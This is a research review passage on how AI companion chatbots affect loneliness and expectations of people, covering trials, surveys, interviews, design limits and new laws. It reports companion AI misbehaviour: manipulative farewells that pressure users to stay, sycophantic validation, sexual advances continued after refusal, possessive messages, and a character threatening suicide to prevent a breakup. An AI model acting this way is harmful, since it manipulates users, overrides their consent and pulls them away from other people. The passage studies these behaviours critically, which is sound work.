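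All three groups used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity with it can't explain why preferences changed so little in the impersonal group. The groups differed in their initial interest in AI, but their preferences still changed by different amounts after Shi and colleagues adjusted for this. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end. This correlation doesn't show that validation affected their choice, because people who confide more give a chatbot more feelings to validate.

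Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people said they would choose a human than an AI. The trial did not track whom they actually went to afterwards.

The results on loneliness and social contact are harder to interpret. Both fell very slightly across all the groups over the four weeks, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended topics, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness could have led to the longer use.

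Voice users were a little less lonely than text users at typical levels of use. The voice versions differed from text in their instructions and in what they said, as well as in timing, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reply speed.

### Comparison or displacement?

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues can support the comparison-level account, since satisfaction was lower, but it can't count against displacement. Although time with other people was not lower, users of the affirming and neutral chatbots had the same number of conversations, so any time these took from friends would have been about the same in both groups and would have cancelled out of the comparison. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between warm and cold chatbots.

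The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence so far for displacement, because people saw more of each other once they had no AI to ask. The possible rise in satisfaction with social interactions could mean that people had stopped comparing their friends with a chatbot, or just that they had spent more time with their friends. Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion chatbot with word games, which also take up time, so their trial provides little evidence about whether ten minutes a day of any solitary activity takes time away from friends.

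The evidence for displacement consists of self-reported behaviour and stated preferences about whom to confide in. The evidence for the comparison-level account consists of one small difference in satisfaction, a small increase in expected effort after a single conversation, and a mediation analysis with another plausible interpretation. Nobody has yet run the most direct test, which is to show chatbot users and non-users the same slow or critical reply from a friend and see whether the users judge it more harshly.

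A single trial could test both accounts by varying affirmation and availability independently. Half the participants would get an affirming companion and half a neutral one, and within each half, some could use it at any hour and others only in the afternoon. If the comparison-level account is right about affirmation, the affirming companion should lower satisfaction with friends even among people who can use it only in the afternoon. If displacement is right, people with round-the-clock access should turn to their friends less, even when the companion is neutral.

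## Surveys, long-term studies and interviews of people who use AI companions

In most of the trials, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot for a few weeks at most. People who choose an AI companion themselves may keep it for years, and many choose one because something is missing from their social lives. They can describe what long use is like, but it is hard to tell which of their troubles came from the companion and which led them to it.

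### How common is it?

Estimates differ mainly because surveys count different things. In the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, where 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, 31% found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. A teenager could give that answer because she enjoys talking to the chatbot or because she finds conversations with her friends unsatisfying. A single survey also can't show whether her opinion of her friends has changed since she started using AI.

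The newest figures for adults come from a survey that Elon University and the polling firm YouGov ran in May 2026. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, report that 27% of 4,031 American adults who use the internet were "companion users", meaning they used AI for emotional or social purposes. This definition was broad enough to include entertainment. Companion users made up 36% of those under 30, 38% of those aged 30 to 49, and 14% of those over 64. The table shows what companion users had done with AI in the previous six months. The last column multiplies each figure by 27% to estimate the share of all online adults.

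| Use of AI | Companion users | All online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Loneliness | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplay | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Concern about people who turn to AI because they are lonely applies to about one online adult in twenty, not one in four. Few of the companion users relied on a dedicated companion app. ChatGPT was the most-used chatbot for 54% of them, Google's Gemini for 27%, and Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, for 1%.

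The wording of a question can affect results as much as the definition does. When the survey asked companion users to describe their relationship with AI, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 45% called it just a tool. But Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* puts the share of them who considered their AI a friend at a third.

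Estimates of how many people use AI for romance vary even more. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that one in seven of 2,431 surveyed Americans aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships chatted with an AI romantic companion. Rainie and Husser's figures imply that only about 4% of online adults under 45 had had a romantic chat with AI in the previous six months. The surveys covered different age groups and asked different questions, and it isn't clear which is more accurate.

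*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites another survey in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Because the question includes people they knew, a student and all of their friends could report the same relationship.

Rainie and Husser also found that 29% of the least sociable companion users had turned to AI out of loneliness, compared with 15% of the most sociable. This could be because lonely people seek out chatbots, or because chatbots make people withdraw.

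### Which comes first, loneliness or the companion?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same adults repeatedly over a year to test whether using AI for companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of the four surveys, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26 to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

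Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People whose use had increased by then tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not detectably predict feeling less connected.

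Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's settled sense of how connected they are. A few months with a chatbot might affect those feelings without changing that settled sense.

The link could also come from measurement error, since the researchers asked only one question about isolation. Suppose Nora and Omar both rate their isolation at 4 out of 7, but Nora is lonelier and happened to answer on a good day. Nora is more likely than Omar to turn to a chatbot. She is also more likely to give a higher rating next time, because her first answer was too low. The analysis would then link the chatbot to an increase in loneliness that never happened. A measure with several questions is less prone to this error, and when the researchers used one, they no longer detected the link.

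Folk and Dunn also accounted for major life events, since a breakup could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot. Breakups predicted feeling less connected but did not predict more chatbot use. A slower change, such as a depression that deepens over several months, could still cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is the stronger half of the result, because it appeared with both measures.

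For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use as companionship had risen from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were confiding in them more a year later, so a habit that begins as entertainment may become more personal.

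Participants who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey reported lower well-being and less time with people in person. Each additional standard deviation in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the first survey, so the result does not just reflect heavy users already being unhappier then.

That adjustment does not settle the order of events, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey. Someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with her friends and then turned to a chatbot would look the same in these data as someone who saw her friends less because of her chatbot. People were also talking to each other less before such chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science article reports an estimate by Valeria Pfeifer that the number of words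 people spoke in a day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019.

If AI companions gradually harm people, heavy use at the start of the study should predict lower well-being a year later. It did so only slightly, with a direct association of −0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and an indirect association of another −0.03 through continued use. Most of the link the study found is therefore between companion use and well-being measured at the same time.

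Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but in their estimates for intensity of use, it accounts for less than a third of the link. About −0.02 runs through in-person contact, and −0.06 remains. The remainder was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

The loss of 63% of the sample may also have distorted the result. Most of those people had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with high well-being were both less likely to return, so heavy users who were doing well would have been the most likely to drop out. Their absence could make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully account for people who didn't answer.

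Yunhao Yuan of Aalto University and colleagues analysed two years of Reddit posts. They matched people who had started posting about AI companions with similar people who had not, and compared how each group's language changed. The companion users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more emotion and wrote more about relationships with others.

Matching reduces the bias caused by lonely people seeking out chatbots, as long as their loneliness shows in their earlier posts. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between the groups, such as one having always been gloomier. But neither method accounts for the effects of something that happened just before a person took up a companion. For example, a man whose wife has died may download Replika and start writing about loneliness in the same week. People may also write more about loneliness because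 they have found a forum where others do.

All three studies try to account for selection, but it could still explain at least part of each result. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks is better evidence that AI use can reduce human contact, because it randomly assigned who gave it up. However, most of its participants used ChatGPT for work, while the people in these three studies used chatbots for company.

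### What users say they expect of people

None of these long-term studies measured whether people had come to expect more of each other, but interviewers have asked about this directly. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had a romance with an AI companion. The interviews lasted about an hour, and most participants later shared excerpts from their chats.

For some of them, expecting more was an improvement. A 20-year-old woman whose former boyfriend never listened to her said talking to a chatbot had shown her what it was like to be heard, and that this changed whom she wanted to date. A 22-year-old man whose mother didn't know how to comfort him decided he needed a partner who could. Their comparison level had risen, but from a low start, and plenty of people could meet the new standard.

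The same man also found himself wishing for a partner who was "a little more obedient", like the companion he had created. He knew this was unrealistic, which suggests that people who understand how a machine differs from a person may still hold the person to the machine's standard. A 19-year-old who had dated xAI's chatbot Grok called it "the perfect model" and said that he now noticed at once how real people fell short of it. He thought this made him a better judge of people.

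The 16 participants' accounts include examples of almost every mechanism that theorists have proposed. The Grok user fits the comparison-level account. One woman had started turning to her AI companion before her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim", which fits displacement. Another woman said that constant validation had left her less able to comfort other people, which looks like loss of practice. A third woman said that keeping up relationships with both AI and people gave her a clearer idea of what people can realistically do, as partner-specific learning would predict. A student whose companion had given her pep talks made friends at college whom she would otherwise have felt too awkward to approach, which fits the secure-base account.

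The same person could get better at some social skills and worse at others. The woman who found it harder to comfort others also said that her companion had taught her to recognize her feelings and pause before reacting, and that she had become more patient when people lashed out at her. A questionnaire that gave her a single score for social skills might have shown no change.

The participants said they now wanted listening, comfort and acceptance from a partner. None of those Chen and Hiniker quote on this subject said they had become less willing to wait for a reply. One 18-year-old valued her companion's instant answers because waiting for busy friends in other cities made her anxious, but she presented the answers as a relief and did not complain about her friends. Similarly, in the three-week trial, the approving chatbot's users were less satisfied with people, although all the chatbots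 replied to everything.

### How much can 16 people show?

A few interviews can show that a reaction exists and how someone makes sense of it, but not how common it is. Four of the 16 participants wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion beyond the screen, in some cases after death. Even if the 16 were a random sample of all young people with AI romances, the true share who have such thoughts could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

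It is just as hard to draw conclusions from what nobody mentioned. If one user in ten had become impatient with friends' slow replies, a random sample of 16 users would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

The sample was also far from random. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and contacted people who had spoken publicly about their experiences. Someone who briefly tried an AI romance and lost interest would be unlikely to volunteer. The participants also can't know how they would have changed without an AI companion. Most people's ideas about love change between 18 and 25, and the woman who resolved to date better listeners had just been through a breakup, which may have led her to the same decision.

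In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 adults who were close to an AI companion to imagine seeing it around them, in a virtual body, through special glasses. For three weeks, participants recorded everyday situations in which they might want it there. The researchers then edited the companion into some of the participants' photographs and interviewed them about the results.

One man thought real relationships could seem "rather flawed" after intimacy with an embodied companion, because a real partner expects him to be gentle and consider her preferences. Another thought getting used to a companion that always responded perfectly could make it harder to engage with people, but might also make him more patient with them.

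These are predictions about a product the participants had not used. The researchers also brought up the risk of distorted social expectations themselves, by including it in a list of risks for participants to rank. The study is better evidence of what current users consider plausible than of how a visible companion would affect them.

Reddit posts have the advantage of being written without a researcher's prompting. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers or otherwise relevant to them. They paraphrased the posts to protect the writers. One user wrote that because the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage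 to confess to a crush.

De Freitas suggests that users may neglect people because they feel responsible for an AI companion. In one post that fits this idea, a user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real. Some companions encourage such feelings by acting upset when a user says they will be away.

Other posts describe companions that acted against users' wishes, including some that continued making sexual advances after the user told them to stop. A teenager whose first romantic partner is an AI companion that ignores a refusal could learn to expect too little of people.

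The numbers in this study are weak evidence about teenagers in general. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, which made posts about problems more likely to appear. They also could not verify anyone's age.

Some users want disagreement as well as approval. In *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), several people described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Disagreement made the companion seem more like someone with a mind of its own. The study drew on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, mostly from people attached to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. None of the interviewees had set out to start a romance.

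An experiment by Dunn and colleagues partly tests users' claims that a companion helped them practise for real life. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, while the others used AI for something unrelated. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The chatbot's positive tone did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. This is evidence against the idea that a supportive rehearsal leads to disappointment, at least over a single conversation.

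### When a company changes the companion

AI companions are available at any hour only as long as the company running them allows it. In February 2023, Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. In work published in 2026, De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. Users who felt this more strongly mourned the old companion more and valued the new one less.

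Replika still replied as promptly and reliably as before, but its users were mourning a particular partner whose manner they had come to expect. Replies from its replacement did not make up for the loss. A human friend's personality can also change, but it does not usually change overnight, for all of their friends at once, because of a business decision.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 had a similar effect on a larger group of users. Lee and colleagues found that posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners had been growing more positive, but became gradually more negative after the release. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of the discussion.

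The decline in mood is less certain than the complaints themselves. Reddit's software limited the researchers to the highest-rated and most recent posts, plus other posts by the same users. The older posts in the sample may therefore have been unusually popular, and a shift from popular posts to ordinary ones could look like a decline in mood. At least one user welcomed the change and was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

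The people Lee and colleagues surveyed rated the AI company as a greater influence on the relationship than their friends and family. Many tried to limit the company's influence by writing instructions for how the companion should behave, keeping documents that recorded their history together, or moving the companion to another company's model. But Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase a post in which a user says that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion.

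Some users lose access altogether. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants found part of her conversation gone, and after she updated the app she could no longer open the chat at all. She wrote to the company, and every time she checked and found nothing there, "it felt like another major blow". A Reddit user described a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another, who had used an app to cope with mental health problems, lost access because of an age restriction.

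Users also end these relationships themselves, but often return. Seven of the 16 participants in Chen and Hiniker's study had broken up with their companion, and five of them later went back. One woman stopped talking to her companion because each update made her wonder whether he was still the same. Within days she missed having someone to tell about a good meal.

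## Limits on how companions behave: design choices and laws

A company concerned about its users' friendships could make its companion reply more slowly, close it at night, make it less agreeable or stop it from pleading with users when they leave. The evidence is better for changing what a companion says than for limiting its speed or hours. In the three-week trial comparing an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, both answered every message, but users of the affirming one were less satisfied with their social lives.

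### Slower replies

A delay makes the companion slower to reply, but it still answers every message. Designers hope that people who sometimes have to wait for a chatbot will stay patient with each other. The experiments on delayed replies can't confirm this, because they measured what people thought of the chatbot. They do suggest that a delay could backfire, since a pause of about two seconds made a chatbot seem warmer and more human to people who had never used one. If people compare their friends mainly with partners that seem human, a short pause could lead them to compare friends with chatbots more, which is the opposite of what designers intended.

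A pause as long as a busy friend's would inconvenience users far more. With a five-minute wait before each reply, a chat with twelve replies would take an hour. That might be tolerable for someone describing her day, but not for someone who needs help with a spreadsheet, and many people use the same general-purpose chatbot for both. Users could also switch to a faster competitor.

### Random or predictable limits?

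A companion would be more like a person if it sometimes ignored a message or took an unpredictable time to answer, but this could also make people rely on it more. De Freitas writes that when attachment figures respond inconsistently, people may become anxious about the relationship and seek more reassurance and closeness. A user whose companion went silent at random might message it more often to check that nothing was wrong.

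Research on conditioning also suggests that a companion that answered unpredictably could make users more persistent. In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked quickly and persistently when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. A user would need several silences in a row to tell that her companion had stopped answering, as with the toy car that answered only some babbles, so she would have a reason to keep trying.

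Random delays can also keep users checking their phones. Two companions could both take 30 minutes to reply on average. If one always takes exactly 30 minutes, its user learns that there is no point in checking after only ten minutes. If the other has about a 3% chance of replying in each minute until it does, any check might find a reply, so its user can't learn from experience when to stop checking.

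Neither line of research shows that this would happen with a chatbot. The pigeons were working for food, and the evidence linking inconsistent care to anxious attachment is mostly correlational. People also have friends who reply irregularly, and few become dependent on them, perhaps partly because a friend's silence, unlike a random delay, usually has a cause that the other person can learn or ask about, such as a shift that ends at five.

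The objection therefore applies much more to random limits than to limits that users know in advance. The infant research doesn't support random limits either. In Tronick's model, infants benefit from repairing mismatches, but users have nothing to repair when software drops their messages at random.

An earlier version of California's companion chatbot bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law has no such clause. If a reply counts as a reward, the clause would also have prohibited random delays that a company had added to benefit its users.

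### Closing hours and session limits

A companion that is unavailable from midnight to six every night is predictable, but how often users can reach it depends on when they try. Someone who makes 10% of her attempts during those hours would reach it 90% of the time, while a man with insomnia who makes 60% of his attempts then would reach it 40% of the time.

The case for closing hours is that people might turn to each other instead. People who gave up AI assistants altogether for two weeks did see more of each other, but a nightly closing time is a much milder change. In late 2025, Character.AI imposed a stricter limit on users under 18. It capped their open-ended chats at two hours a day, then lowered the cap and removed these chats altogether by 25 November. The company acted out of concern for safety and did not set up a comparison group, so it is unclear how the change affected the teenagers'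 friendships.

Closing companion apps at night could be dangerous for someone in crisis. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. They can't know what they would have done without the app, but even a small true effect would matter. De Freitas also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to messages about self-harm, so keeping an app open won't necessarily help.

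A company could keep the companion available after closing time to anyone who seems to be in danger. Suppose 10,000 people try to use it one night and 100 of them are in crisis. A strict filter might recognize 90 of the 100 and admit few others. A looser one might recognize 98 but also admit 3,000 people who simply want to talk. The looser filter is safer, because letting in someone who only wants company does little harm, but it allows nearly a third of users to ignore the closing time. People may also learn which words get them in.

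Limits on a companion's hours harm isolated people in a different way. If the companion shuts off at nine in the evening, a student might knock on a neighbour's door. But the housebound widow whom Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht would not deprive of a companion might just spend a longer evening alone, because the limit frees up her time without giving her anyone to spend it with.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, note that even simple voice agents can serve as assistive technology for autistic adolescents and for people with multiple sclerosis or limited mobility. If a company limits sessions by time, disabled users who type slowly can say less than other users. In 30 minutes, someone who types 40 words a minute can write 1,200 words, while someone who types 8 words a minute with an eye-tracker can write only 240. Limiting the number of messages instead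 would treat them more equally. Exemptions would also help, but users would have to tell the company about their disabilities.

Knox and colleagues also consider a more drastic limit, ending the relationship itself. They suggest that because AI companions, unlike people, may persist indefinitely, users could feel obliged to keep caring for them. Some Reddit users describe guilt at deleting a companion or leaving it idle. But users might object strongly if a company programmed their companion to die. Children were distressed in the 1990s when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. Some later Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, which Knox and colleagues offer as a gentler model. The paper does not test these hypotheses.

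### Less approval and more disagreement

Reducing affirmation has the most direct experimental support of these limits, though the effect on satisfaction was small. The companion stays as fast and available as before, so people who need help at night can still use it.

The main drawback of making chatbots less affirming is that the first company to do it may lose customers. When people tried unlabelled chatbots, more than half preferred the affirming one. The risk of losing customers is an argument for a rule that applies to every company.

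Users would also lose some comfort, but less than it might seem, because a companion can acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing what they did. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is a second paper that appears to draw on their interviews with 16 young adults who had AI romances. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that each retreat protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do." She came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. The companion could have been kind about her discouragement without praising her habit of giving up.

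Some researchers would go further and have companions disagree with users, so that users can practice reconciling. The idea resembles Tronick's account of repair, but his evidence concerns infants and their mothers. A companion also has only the user's account of a quarrel and may disagree when the user is right. If a company required it to object to a fixed share of messages, such as one in ten, some objections would be as unwarranted as flattery.

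Quarrels can also be a way to keep users. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that their companions had baited them into arguments. A companion that alternates between coldness and affection creates the same unpredictability as random delays. A companion that questions whether a user treated her sister fairly gives her practice she could use with her sister, unlike one that accuses her of not loving it enough.

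### Reminders that the partner is a machine

A reminder doesn't change how fast replies come or how approving they are. It counts as an unprompted message, so it lowers the necessity index, but only very slightly. After three hours with one reply a minute, a single reminder would lower the index from 1 to 180/181, or about 0.994.

Supporters of reminding users that a companion is an AI expect the reminders to have a psychological effect. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process by which some of them become attached.

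Some users can easily know that a companion is virtual and still feel attached to it. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists." He would learn nothing new from a reminder that she is a machine, but the interruption might still break the mood. That could be helpful in the fourth hour of roleplay but painful in the middle of a confession.

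Reminders to take a break have a more practical aim, since people lose track of time more easily than they forget that a chatbot isn't a person. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and Character.AI notifies users after an hour. To find out whether the reminders help, a study would have to randomly assign people to different intervals, or to none, and record whether they took a break and whether they then had more contact with other people. Some might close the app only to watch television.

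The interval also determines who sees a reminder. A teenager who talks to a companion for 20 minutes eight times a day spends two hours and 40 minutes with it but may never use it for three hours without a break.

### Encouragement to turn to people

A companion could suggest that the user call a friend. This is meant to counter displacement and doesn't change the companion's contingency or availability. Talking to a stranger or texting a fellow student helped people in experiments, but the researchers arranged those conversations. A chatbot can only recommend a conversation, and the user may not follow the advice.

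The advice can also be wrong for the person who receives it. A companion shouldn't tell a teenager with a violent father to confide in her parents, and a man with no friends may take "talk to a friend" as a polite dismissal. Companions can also undercut the advice as they give it. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

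### No unprompted messages

If a company stopped its companion from starting conversations, the necessity index would rise to 1. By that measure, the companion would become less like a person, because the mothers in the infant studies acted mostly without any prompt from the baby. The objection that companions are too perfectly contingent is therefore, strictly speaking, an argument for more unprompted messages.

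The better argument for this limit is that the messages can pull users away from people. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants disliked getting notifications from her companion while she was visiting her boyfriend in another city. One read, "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

A complete ban would also remove messages that people want. An isolated man may be glad to be asked how he slept, and a woman recovering from depression may want a reminder to eat lunch. Users could schedule such messages themselves, so that they would know when to expect them and the company could not time them for when a user seemed likely to stop using the companion.

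### No appeals when the user leaves

When a companion answers "goodbye" by pleading with the user to stay, its reply is still prompt and still depends on what the user said, so banning such pleas changes none of the measures. But there is more direct evidence for this limit than for most of the others, at least about how people behave in the next few minutes.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, depending on the data set. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations, so the users who say goodbye, and who can then be shown a message urging them to stay, tend to be an app's more engaged users.

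The researchers then tested six companion apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and sent a preset goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and 31% when Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Apps also claimed that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, and used roleplay in which the character physically held the user back.

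The paper's abstract describes the farewells as real, but no human user wrote them. It also isn't clear how much of this behaviour the companies intended. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and their creators may have written some of them to be possessive. Flourish's result shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave without pleading with them to stay.

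De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

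| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

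All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five, and curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" hook. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just claimed to be restraining them.

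In the last column, users say they would punish an app for neediness or coercion, but they barely notice the hook, which was the most effective tactic. Without a law, a company that responded only to complaints would therefore keep the tactic that holds people longest. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to need an established bond.

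Even the hook, though, added less than a minute and a half on average. The friendly farewell also closed the conversation while the other replies invited an answer, so an innocent question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might have kept people a little longer too. The experiments didn't test whether people came back the next day or saw less of their friends.

In interviews, people can describe what happens after months with a companion, when more is at stake. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that ended each reply with another question, repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them, or said they feared the user would leave when life improved. One woman said a possessive character threatened to kill itself when she wanted to end their relationship. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill man in a novel. She was frightened even though she knew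 it was not a real person, and said she was scared to try an AI relationship again. As in the first paper, the participants were volunteers and may not be typical.

Banning these appeals would take very little away from users, because a companion could still say a warm goodbye. The one important exception is a goodbye that may mean the user is considering suicide, such as "I won't be around tomorrow", which a companion should not treat as a request to log off.

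### What the laws require

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version would have required reminders every three hours for all users, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

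New York requires companions to tell users of every age that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's business law, a companion must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

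A much stricter New York law for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids twelve kinds of feature and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It covers nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, including general-purpose ones.

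China's rules came into force on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't offer such interaction. According to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), services must give all users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Users who show signs of dependence must also get additional warnings that the content comes from an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users.

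The table compares these rules with the limits discussed above.

| Limit | California SB 243 | New York, all ages | New York, minors (from 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | None | None | None | None |
| Hours or session length | None | None | None | Time limits must be an option in a mode for minors |
| Less affirmation | None | None | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive catering that causes dependence and damages real relationships |
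| Disagreement and repair | None | None | None | None |
| Reminders | Every 3 hours for known minors | At the start and every 3 hours | No suggestion that the chatbot is human | Every 2 hours of continuous use |
| Turning to people | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services | No encouragement to isolate oneself or avoid help | Replacing social contact must not be a goal of the service |
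| Unprompted messages | None | None | No unprompted emotional appeals or questions about feelings | None |
| Appeals on leaving | None | None | No emotional appeals | Service must stop when asked |

New York's law for minors is the closest match to the experimental evidence on affirmation, but it does not define flattery or sycophancy. The law reduces flattery, but it also bans one natural form of disagreement by forbidding a chatbot to present anything as its personal opinion. A companion could explain to a boy how his sister might see their quarrel, but it could not say "I think you owe her an apology."

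Another provision prevents companions from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. Remembering details can make a companion seem to care, as one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said hers did. But in the four-week British trial with adults, giving a chatbot a memory made little difference to attachment. The provision could also do serious harm. Read literally, it would prevent a companion from taking Monday's conversation into account if a 15-year-old mentioned self-harm that day and came back on Wednesday.

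The law also affects adults, because a company can't offer the forbidden features to anyone until it has checked that the person is not a minor. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. An isolated adult who doesn't want to prove his age would get the restricted version. Each company must offer at least one method of checking that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

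China's ban on excessive catering is the only one of these rules that mentions damage to real relationships. It seems to require a regulator to prove that the catering caused dependence and that relationships suffered, which would be hard with existing evidence. China's exit rule is easier to enforce. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and not continue the conversation to hold them back. That would cover the "one more thing" hook, which New York's ban on emotional appeals might miss. Fines are low, however, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone's life or health has suffered.

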